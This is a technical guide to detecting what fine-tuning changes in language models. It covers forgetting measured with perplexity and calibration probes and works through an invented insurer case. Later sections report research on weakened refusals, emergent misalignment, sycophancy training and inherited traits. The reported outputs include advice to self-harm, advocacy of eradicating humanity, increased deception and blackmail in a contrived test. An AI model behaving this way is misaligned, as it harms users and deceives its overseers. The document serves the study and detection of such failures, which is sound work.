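| Up | Steady | A new style or format, worse prediction of one domain or language, or forgetting in which confidence fell along with accuracy. | Break the loss down by domain and by position in the document, then compare answers question by question. |
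| Steady | Off | Higher confidence without forgetting, a new answer format, or loss of facts too rare to affect the average loss. | Separate the change in confidence from the change in accuracy, read some raw answers, and fit a temperature. |
| Up | Off | Broad forgetting, too many epochs, too high a learning rate, or a new format that disturbs both probes. | Compare with a control run, then question by question, then try to recover the lost answers. |

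A large fall in perplexity also needs investigating, because a chat model can get better at predicting web text as it reverts towards its base model.

The table gives only likely causes. Comparing the two models question by question is useful in all four cases and takes almost no extra work, because the calibration probe has already marked all their answers.

### Counting the answers that changed

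Harmon and colleagues argue that average scores are a poor measure of forgetting, since knowing one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the questions that went from right to wrong ($F$, for forgetting) and from wrong to right ($BT$, for backward transfer), each as a share of all $N$ questions:

$$F = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{N}, \qquad BT = \frac{\text{wrong before, right after}}{N}$$

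The change in accuracy is the share of questions the model newly gets right ($BT$) minus the share it newly gets wrong ($F$), so the same change can result from very different amounts of forgetting. If accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 80% to 70%, the model may have lost 100 correct answers and gained none, or lost 300 and gained 200.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the $k$ options. Out of every $k$ guesses, $k-1$ are then wrong, so a model with accuracy $a$ has guessed correctly on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. With four options and an accuracy of 80%, that is 6.7%, and the model really knows the other 73.3%. The correction multiplies the share of lucky guesses before training by the error rate afterwards:

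$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\ 0)$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the chance term is $0.067 \times 0.30$, or 2%. If the model lost 10% of the answers and gained none, the corrected figure is 8%. Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for the same example, both in their October 2025 draft and in the version published at ICLR 2026. This appears to be a slip, since their formula gives 8%.

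The formula also underestimates luck. It gives a lucky guess the same 30% chance of being wrong after training as any other answer. But if the model had to guess at a question before, it will probably have to guess again, and then it has a 75% chance of being wrong. The table follows the knows-or-guesses assumption through for a model that has learned nothing new:

| | Share of questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
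|---|---|---|---|
| Known before and after | 60.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Known before, guessed after | 13.3% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Guessed both times | 26.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Total | 100% | 15.0% | 5.0% |

Accuracy still falls from 80% to 70%, but 15% of the answers go from right to wrong. The model has forgotten 13.3% of the answers, and the formula gives a close figure, 13%, only because two errors nearly cancel. The formula subtracts 2 points for luck instead of 5, and it omits the 3.3% of questions where the model forgot the answer but guessed it correctly.

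Real models don't guess evenly either, and one that always prefers the same wrong option will produce fewer chance changes than the table suggests. Measuring the chance changes is safer than relying on the table. Harmon and colleagues sampled every model's answers with at least three random seeds. When they counted only the questions on which two seeds agreed, both before and after training, the overall pattern stayed the same. A team that reads option probabilities has no sampling noise to measure, but it can count the changed answers in a control run.

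The perplexity probe allows a similar comparison between documents. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) measures forgetting on each text as the rise in loss and records it in a table with a row for each fine-tuning task and a column for each text. With several runs in such a table, a team can see whether loss rises on the same documents every time or only after training on certain data. A rise on the same documents every time would suggest a problem with the training recipe.

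### Forgetting in about 30 released models

Harmon and colleagues applied their corrected counts to released models. The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over the test categories.

| Training | Models | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, four sizes | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| More pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
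| Instruction tuning | Nine Qwen and Llama models | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, small datasets | Three s1.1 and two LIMO models | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning, large mixed datasets | Three OpenThinker models | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
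| Reasoning, large code datasets | Two Nemotron models | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Decentralised reinforcement learning | Intellect-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Most of these models forgot little by the standard of Harmon and colleagues, who call forgetting between 10% and 20% moderate. Training on small datasets did little damage, and larger models usually forgot less than smaller ones of the same family. With large datasets, training on a single subject did more damage than training on a mixture.

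The paper lists OpenMath2, which had the worst result (28.8%), among models tuned from instruction-tuned ones, but its starting scores are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 base model. The 28.8% therefore includes every change since pretraining.

Instruction tuning hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's average score, because the model lost the ability to answer 10.8% of the questions and gained the ability to answer another 11.4%. The paper estimates that before tuning the model could answer only 54.5% of the questions without guessing, so the average hid the loss of about a fifth of those.

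| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 | 19.3 |

The tests measure less than their category names suggest. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films, and "general knowledge" includes counting objects. Prompts for base models included worked examples before each question, but prompts for instruction-tuned models did not, so some of the apparent forgetting may come from the missing examples.

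Comparisons of released models are also weak evidence about causes, because the models differ in data, size and starting point. This comparison found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the controlled experiments by Chen and colleagues are a better guide for a team choosing between them.

### Lost knowledge or lost access

Once a team knows which answers changed, it can test whether the tuned model still has the knowledge. Thede and colleagues distinguish between what a model can do, what it does by default, and whether it follows a required format. An answer can be marked wrong because of a failure in any of the three.

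Reading some of the answers newly marked wrong takes a few minutes and may show whether the model has really forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues found programming models that assigned the right answer to a variable and printed it, which their marking script couldn't recognise. Other models answered with a number from the options instead of the option's letter. When a second language model extracted the answers, the result for Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct became less extreme, though the general trends stayed the same. The extracting model's prompt included the correct answer, which could bias it towards finding that answer in the response. It is safer to extract the answer without showing the model the key, then compare the two.

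The next test is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. This removed much of the apparent forgetting in the models that had received extra pretraining. Harmon and colleagues call such apparent loss "specious forgetting", also known as "spurious forgetting". Worked examples are unsuitable for tests of truthfulness or safety because they show the model how to behave. Examples that demonstrate only the answer format avoid most of this problem.

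A team can also retest the fine-tuned model with the reference model's original template and standing instructions. Harmon and colleagues summarise Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) as finding that fine-tuning skews how a model infers its task, without erasing its abilities. The meal estimators that reported carbohydrates in "Hello, world!" fit this description. If this is what happened, lost answers should return when the same question is put in a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data. If they return only then, the model probably still has the knowledge but treats most prompts as the new task.

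When no prompt works, the team can briefly retrain a copy of the model on web text, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues did to tell pseudo forgetting from actual forgetting. They used about 40,000 passages that Llama 2 already predicted well, with as many tokens in total as one epoch of their instruction data. One pass over these passages brought every tuned model's perplexity back near the original level, including the late-epoch models that had lost knowledge. Normal perplexity after retraining is therefore no evidence that the knowledge has returned, so the team has to test the retrained copy on the questions again.

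The last method is to mix the weights of the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{reference}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Mixing needs no training, but it can break the model, so a failed mixture is not evidence about what the tuned model knows. Harmon and colleagues measured how far each model's weights had moved, as a percentage of the size of the starting weights. Mixing slightly improved OpenThinker, whose weights had moved 1.8%. OpenThinker3's had moved 20%, and its mixtures often repeated words without reaching an answer. Mixing also made Qwen2.5-Coder worse, after its weights had moved 87%.

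The distance the weights move during fine-tuning does not measure forgetting. Two papers report different results for evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves the model in the directions that score well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that the method moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and that the model got steadily worse at an earlier task. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models generally kept their performance on other tasks despite large movements. It argues that the first paper's result came from one model, one small training set and one test, so it may reflect overfitting to that training set. But it also found drops on some tasks, so its results don't show that the method is safe. Scores on earlier tasks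 can also dip and recover during training, so the team should test neighbouring checkpoints before treating a loss as permanent.

### What recovery does not prove

Recovered answers are good evidence of lost access only if the recovery method couldn't have supplied the knowledge. Worked examples in the prompt supply very little, but retraining may supply more because web text can contain the facts being tested. Giving the reference model the same extra training shows whether it learns anything new from the text, but not whether the tuned model relearned facts it had forgotten, since the reference model never forgot them.

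Mixed weights contain part of the reference model, so they can restore an answer that the tuned model had lost completely. So can the method that Tang, Hua and colleagues propose, in which the reference model takes the tuned model's reply as input and generates the final answer. Across their tests, this closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities. It may be a good way to deploy a damaged model if a team can run two models for every query. But the final answer comes from the unchanged reference model, so the result is not evidence of what the tuned weights have kept.

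Retesting only the lost questions also exaggerates recovery. A model that guesses among four options will get a quarter of them right by chance, and some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. Both models should answer the full set again with the same prompt, and the team should compare the gap between their scores on the first test with the gap on the retest.

Failure to recover the knowledge by prompting is weak evidence that it is gone, because another prompt might have worked. Even if prompting recovers all of it, the fault still needs fixing, because users type ordinary questions instead of the recovery prompt. Knowing that the model has lost only access to the knowledge mainly affects the choice of remedy, since a new prompt or a little extra training may be enough.

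### An invented case, from alarm to decision

In this invented case, an insurer uses only English files to fine-tune an instruction-tuned model to summarise claims. The insurer also has German customers. Its probe text has four equal parts: English web pages, English reference articles, program code and German web pages. The team has set a limit of 0.02 nats for the average and for each part.

After training, the average loss rose by 0.031 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.038. On 2,000 four-option questions, mean confidence stayed at 74% while accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, so the overconfidence gap grew from 2 points to 6. Both probes are past their limits.

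The loss has risen by 0.088 nats on the German pages and by an average of 0.012 on the other three parts. The rise on German pages persists to the end of long documents, so it isn't just caused by the model predicting a different kind of text at the start. A control run, trained on the reference model's own answers, shows a rise of 0.011 in every part. The training recipe therefore accounts for nearly all of the change in English and code, but most of the German rise comes from the data.

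The questions show the same pattern:

| 1,000 questions each | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% | 76% | 60 | 60 |
| German | 68% | 60% | 130 | 50 |

In the control run, about 60 answers changed in each direction in both languages, so the English changes are no more than the recipe produces by itself. The lost German answers explain the calibration alarm, because confidence hasn't moved and those losses account for the whole increase in the gap.

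The team then tries to recover the German answers. With five worked examples in German, the reference model scores 70% and the tuned model 65%, which narrows the gap from 8 points to 5. The team also briefly trains copies of both models on German web text from a separate source. With the same examples in the prompt, the reference copy scores 70% and the tuned copy 69%. The interval for this difference is from a 3-point loss to a 1-point gain. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, although the German text may have restored some of it.

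The team has German customers, so it can't accept the model as it is, though it could if the model were only for English claims. Asking those customers to supply worked examples wouldn't solve the problem. The team tries two new runs, one with half the learning rate and one in which 5% of the training data is a mix of general text and the reference model's own answers, both partly in German.

| Run | Claims score | Rise in loss, English and code | Rise in loss, German | German accuracy |
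|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 61 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| First run | 88 | 0.012 | 0.088 | 60% |
| Half the learning rate | 84 | 0.008 | 0.061 | 63% |
| 5% old data | 87 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 67% |

Lowering the learning rate lowers the score on claims by 4 points and leaves most of the damage on German, as was likely given the control run. A lower learning rate would have been the better remedy if the control run had reproduced most of the rise. Mixing in old data lowers the score on claims by one point and brings every part of the probe text within the limit, so the team discards the first run and keeps the mixed one. If both new runs had failed on German or lost most of the gain on claims, the team would have discarded all three runs and kept using the reference model.

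Because the team used the German questions to choose between runs, the chosen model's score on them may be too high. The team therefore tests that model on 1,000 new German questions, and it scores 66%, compared with 67% for the reference model. The team waits for this result before starting the wider behaviour tests that it requires for a release.

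## What the probes miss outside the text and questions they use

The insurer discovered the damage to German only because its probes included German pages and questions. If the probes had covered only English and program code, both would have stayed within their limits, and the team would have deployed the model from the first run. A broader probe set fixes an omission like that. Other changes affect so few inputs that no practical probe set would detect them, or affect something that neither perplexity nor calibration measures.

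### How a change escapes both measurements

Suppose fine-tuning raises the loss by 1 nat per token on one document in 10,000 and leaves the others alone. If all documents are equally long, the average loss rises by 0.0001 nats. The earlier probe of 2,000 documents could reliably detect a rise of 0.009, which is 90 times as large. It probably wouldn't contain an affected document anyway, since the chance of drawing at least one is

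$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.18$$

With the same spread between documents, detecting a rise of 0.0001 nats in the average would take almost 18 million documents. If the team knew which kind of document to test, 100 of them would be plenty, because a rise of 1 nat would be more than 60 times its standard error.

Averaging over calibration questions dilutes rare damage in the same way. If the model gets one more question in 10,000 wrong while staying just as confident, the overconfidence gap grows by 0.0001. Behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger can leave both measurements unchanged unless the probe contains the trigger.

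Scoring fixed text also hides changes in what the model generates, such as the gibberish in the earlier example. Suppose the reference model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time, and the tuned model does so 60% of the time. On a stored 200-token refusal, only the first word becomes less probable, so the average loss rises by just $\ln(0.99/0.60)/200$, or 0.0025 nats per token. But if the model complies whenever it doesn't refuse, it now complies with 40 of every 100 such requests instead of one.

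Finally, neither perplexity nor calibration measures a model's values. The web contains fraudulent emails as well as medical advice, and a model with a low loss predicts both well, so the loss doesn't indicate which it would write for a user who asks for help. Similarly, a model could pick the correct option in a medical exam with a well-calibrated confidence of 90%, then recommend something dangerous to a patient who raises the same problem in conversation.

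How often this happens in practice is harder to establish, because few studies of changed behaviour also measure perplexity or calibration.

### Capabilities that standard benchmarks leave out

Thede and colleagues built the CapTrack test suite from 28 public benchmarks to catch changes that accuracy scores miss. It tests what a model can do, how it behaves by default (such as how readily it refuses and how much it leaves out), and how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by producing valid JSON or keeping to a request made earlier in the conversation.

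The researchers tuned seven models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on the instruction-following test IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. These changes are relative to the starting score, so a model that had answered 80% of the multilingual questions correctly would now answer about 67% correctly.

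Other models changed more. The table gives the relative changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Key points covered in answers | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

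The Gemma models followed instructions almost as well as before, but their answers had become much shorter and covered fewer of the key points.

Lawyers may prefer short answers, so not every fall is damage. Thede and colleagues tested how models handle incomplete requests by cutting the last 100 tokens, including the question, off long prompts. Gemma models refused more often, so the rate at which they attempted a response fell by 54.9%, one of the largest falls. The metric counts this as forgetting, but declining to answer a missing question could equally be an improvement.

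CapTrack includes neither perplexity nor calibration, so the claim that the probes would have missed these changes is an inference. That inference is weak for the multilingual loss, which a perplexity probe with enough text in the affected languages might well have caught. It is stronger for the shorter answers, since a model can start writing shorter replies without getting worse at predicting long articles. The changes were also only weakly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of 0.21 across all pairs of capabilities in the suite, so no single number could have tracked them all.

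Mixing old data into the training doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same either. When Thede and colleagues left the general examples out of the legal mixture, some capabilities suffered more and others less. A little old data can almost stop the rise in loss, so perplexity could stay steady while the model's default behaviour still drifts. However, nobody has tested both effects on the same models.

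A single reply can also contain both an improvement and a loss. Tang, Hua and colleagues gave eight models tuned on English mathematics a set of problems with formatting rules, such as writing only in lowercase. The tuned models solved 65.0% of the problems correctly, up from 40.6% for the original models, but their score for obeying the rules fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. One tuned model solved a polynomial problem correctly but broke the lowercase rule by writing a capital R. A calibration probe that marks only the mathematics would count that reply as a success.

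### Weakened refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can undo some of this training even if the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023, warning in their paper's title that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, summarise this and related work as showing that a small amount of data is enough to cause the damage and that LoRA doesn't prevent it.

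New content seems to weaken safety more than the process of fine-tuning does. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* compares training on the answers in two general instruction datasets with training on the model's own answers to the same questions. Training on the model's own answers led to far less harmful behaviour. On one dataset, one epoch of this training made the model safer, though longer training eventually made it slightly less safe than at the start. A team would use the same kind of control run for perplexity, so it could add a few hundred dangerous requests to the evaluation of both runs to measure how much of any loss of safety comes from the data.

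*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that measured safety can also improve after harmless fine-tuning, depending on the benchmark and the judge. Models trained to reply only with yes, no or an option letter may lose the ability to write coherent text, which makes their replies to a safety benchmark difficult to score. The paper therefore recommends always measuring perplexity on the model's own replies, much like the outside-model scoring described earlier. This helps a team decide whether a safety score is meaningful, but a fluent reply can still be harmful.

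*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) gives direct evidence that fluency and safety can change independently, though it studies watermarking rather than fine-tuning. Watermarking alters a model's choice of words so that software can recognise its text later, and in these experiments it also made answers less safe. Generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity did not reliably make the answers safer, but choosing with a model trained to score answer quality did improve them.

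Perplexity may be more useful before safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measures how improbable the refusals and other safe replies used for training are under a base model. More improbable examples tend to go with more forgetting during later fine-tuning, but the overall correlation is only 0.28, which leaves about 92% of the variation unexplained. The paper recommends the measurement for comparing sets of safety examples and warns against substituting it for direct safety tests.

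No study appears to have measured perplexity on outside text, or calibration, before and after fine-tuning in models whose refusals weakened in this way. Both probes would plausibly miss the change, though, because refusals make up very little of the web and don't appear in exam questions at all.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior outside that task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, gave harmful replies to prompts unrelated to programming. Domingues and colleagues recount that these replies told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it with bad advice, with rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and even with data whose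 individual examples looked harmless.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, each tuned on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination, toxic language and hallucination, and excluded items from the same domain as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of bad behaviour, their measure is

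$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

so a rise from 20% to 40% gives 0.25, a quarter of the way to the worst possible result. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no shift.

The next table averages each model's results over the 13 datasets. Capability is the mean score on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following. Coherence is the share of replies that a judging model rated as meaningful. Both changes are in percentage points.

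| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Three models became clearly more misaligned while scoring slightly higher on the capability tests. Ministral is a less certain case because part of its shift may come from lost capability.

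Most of the affected models also wrote more incoherent replies, so scoring their output with an outside model might have shown a problem without identifying the harm. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest example of a change that such a check would miss. Its capability and coherence hardly changed, but its deception score shifted by 0.425. The models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70% before training, so this shift corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

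These results come from one training run per model and dataset, and other language models judged the replies. Domingues and colleagues didn't measure perplexity or calibration, and no other source is known to report them for emergently misaligned models. The conclusion that the probes miss this change is therefore also an inference, and they may miss only part of it. Hallucination shifted by 0.406 in the Llama model and 0.320 in Qwen3-8B, so a calibration probe that asked for factual answers in free text might have detected some of the change.

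### Calibration after sycophancy training

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) measured calibration after training intended to corrupt a model's behaviour. The training used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with a wrong answer that the user suggested, with a smaller reward for words such as "definitely". Sahoo then calculated calibration from the model's probabilities for the answer options on 1,000 MMLU questions.

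| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 |
| After neutral fine-tuning on trivia | 53.9% | 0.099 |
| After sycophancy training | 54.9% | 0.103 |

The rise of 0.006 is far from significant ($p = 0.38$), so the "collapse" in the title refers to something stronger training might cause, not to an observed result.

The experiment doesn't establish that calibration can miss sycophancy, because the paper doesn't report how sycophantic the model became. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that it resisted the training. If its behaviour barely changed, there was little new sycophancy for calibration probes to detect.

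The MMLU questions also contained no user suggestions, so they could not test whether the model agrees with users who are wrong. A more informative probe would present each question twice, once alone and once with a user's wrong suggestion, and compare accuracy and confidence. A sycophantic model could be well calibrated on the plain questions but badly overconfident on those with wrong suggestions.

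### Traits inherited from another model

Fine-tuning data often consist of answers written by another model, called the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to them, an effect they named subliminal learning. According to Anthropic's research blog, language models asked to classify the examples couldn't reliably detect the traits, and neither could people who read many of the examples.

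The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the teacher's trait to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. The signal therefore seems to lie in patterns specific to one model rather than in the meaning of the text. Control runs often use answers generated by the reference model. If an altered copy generated those answers, the control model could acquire the same trait as the tuned model, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

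Traits can also pass between models that started from different weights. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning. The team's next post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, investigates why deleting the offending examples often doesn't remove such a trait. It looks most closely at two traits, a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 and a willingness to use blackmail in a contrived test.

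The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, which came from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not with Olmo's original training answers, which came from other models. Since the prompts were identical, the traits must have come from the answers.

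The date trait appeared when the training data combined Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date with Olmo's answers to the rest. It didn't appear when the two models' answers were swapped. Yet deleting those 734 prompts from the full set of Gemini answers had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 role-play prompts. The model apparently learned the behaviour from the remaining examples once the obvious ones were gone.

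Google DeepMind considers these results evidence against subliminal learning as the cause, because the teacher and student had different initial weights. The traits also transferred unevenly. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers but resorted to blackmail more often.

The post reports no perplexity or calibration results, and there are no known results of either kind for subliminal learning. The claim that the probes miss inherited traits is therefore also an inference, but the date trait shows how they could miss one. A model might predict every word of a 2026 document as well as it did before, yet question the date when a user asks for a summary.

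### Text closer to deployment

The simplest improvement is to choose probe text that resembles what users will send. Suppose the affected inputs make up one in 10,000 web pages but one in 50 customer requests. A 1-nat rise in loss on those inputs then raises the average loss on customer requests by 0.02 nats, which the earlier probe could detect.

The type of task seems to matter more than the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on harmful answers for one combination of subject and task, then tested them on others. On tutoring prompts in any subject, models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved much more than models trained on bad critiques. Changing the subject alone made relatively little difference. A team that deploys a tutor should therefore include tutoring requests in its probe, and perhaps advice and criticism, instead of collecting web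 pages on more subjects.

Probe text that more closely resembles deployment traffic still does not cover requests that nobody has sent yet. If the script only scores stored replies, it also does not test what the tuned model would write itself.

### Divergence on the model's own conversations

The reverse divergence described earlier, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, does cover the tuned model's own writing, because teams estimate it from that model's replies.

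Say the reference model gives a harmful reply to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts, and the tuned model does so once in five. If both models word each kind of reply in the same way, the divergence on the tuned model's replies is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.0001} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9999} \approx 1.34 \text{ nats}$$

per reply, compared with 0.22 on replies from the reference model. Spread over 200 tokens, 1.34 nats is less than 0.007 per token, so the script should keep the total for each reply. The tuned model gives each harmful reply a log-probability 7.6 nats higher than the reference model does, and each harmless one a log-probability 0.2 nats lower. Sorting the replies by this difference brings the harmful ones to the top, where someone can read them.

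A new greeting or a switch to JSON can produce as large a difference as a harmful change, so evaluators can use the number to decide where to look but not to judge whether the change is bad. We know of no published test of this method on misaligned models.

The closest evidence comes from using divergence as a penalty during training, which holds back legitimate learning along with harmful change. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained with such a penalty learned to simplify algebra when the operators had their usual meaning but failed the task's other three levels. In a separate test, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with it.

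### Behavioural tests

Of these checks, only tests of specific behaviour measure the harm itself, but they cover only the behaviours someone thought to include. Studies of emergent misalignment usually rely on eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. Domingues and colleagues put the same questions to their tuned models. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18 on the larger test. Training on one mathematics dataset also produced a rate of 0.00, although deception had shifted by 0.31.

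The eight questions reflected the overall size of the change (their rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84), but they were much worse at showing which behaviour had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Detecting rare behaviour also requires a large number of replies. If none of 300 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies with no harmful ones, and a person or an automated grader has to judge each reply.

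When a test finds harm, the team can look for the training examples that caused it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the weight change that each training example would produce with the change that would make the observed harmful output more likely. For models tuned on insecure code, this comparison separated the insecure examples from closely matched secure ones with an AUC of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance. The method needs an example of the harmful output, so it can explain a failure that a behavioural test has found but can't replace the test.

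### Comparing internal activations

The last approach is to run both models on the same text and subtract their activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. If the differences point in a consistent direction across many texts, fine-tuning has changed something general, even where the most probable next word is still the same.

Some researchers attribute emergent misalignment to a few such directions, which fine-tuning strengthens and which together act like a harmful persona. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts overlapped moderately or highly with those on unrelated evaluation prompts. A team might therefore see traces of narrow fine-tuning on prompts unrelated to its training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that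 the original model's activations on a prompt could predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning, which could help a team choose test prompts before training.

Overlapping shifts show that a change has spread but not that it is harmful, because successful training on good data also changes activations. As with loss, the team needs a control run for comparison. It also needs the weights of both models, so it can't use this method on models available only through an interface. Someone still has to test the model and read its replies to find out what an unexplained shift does.
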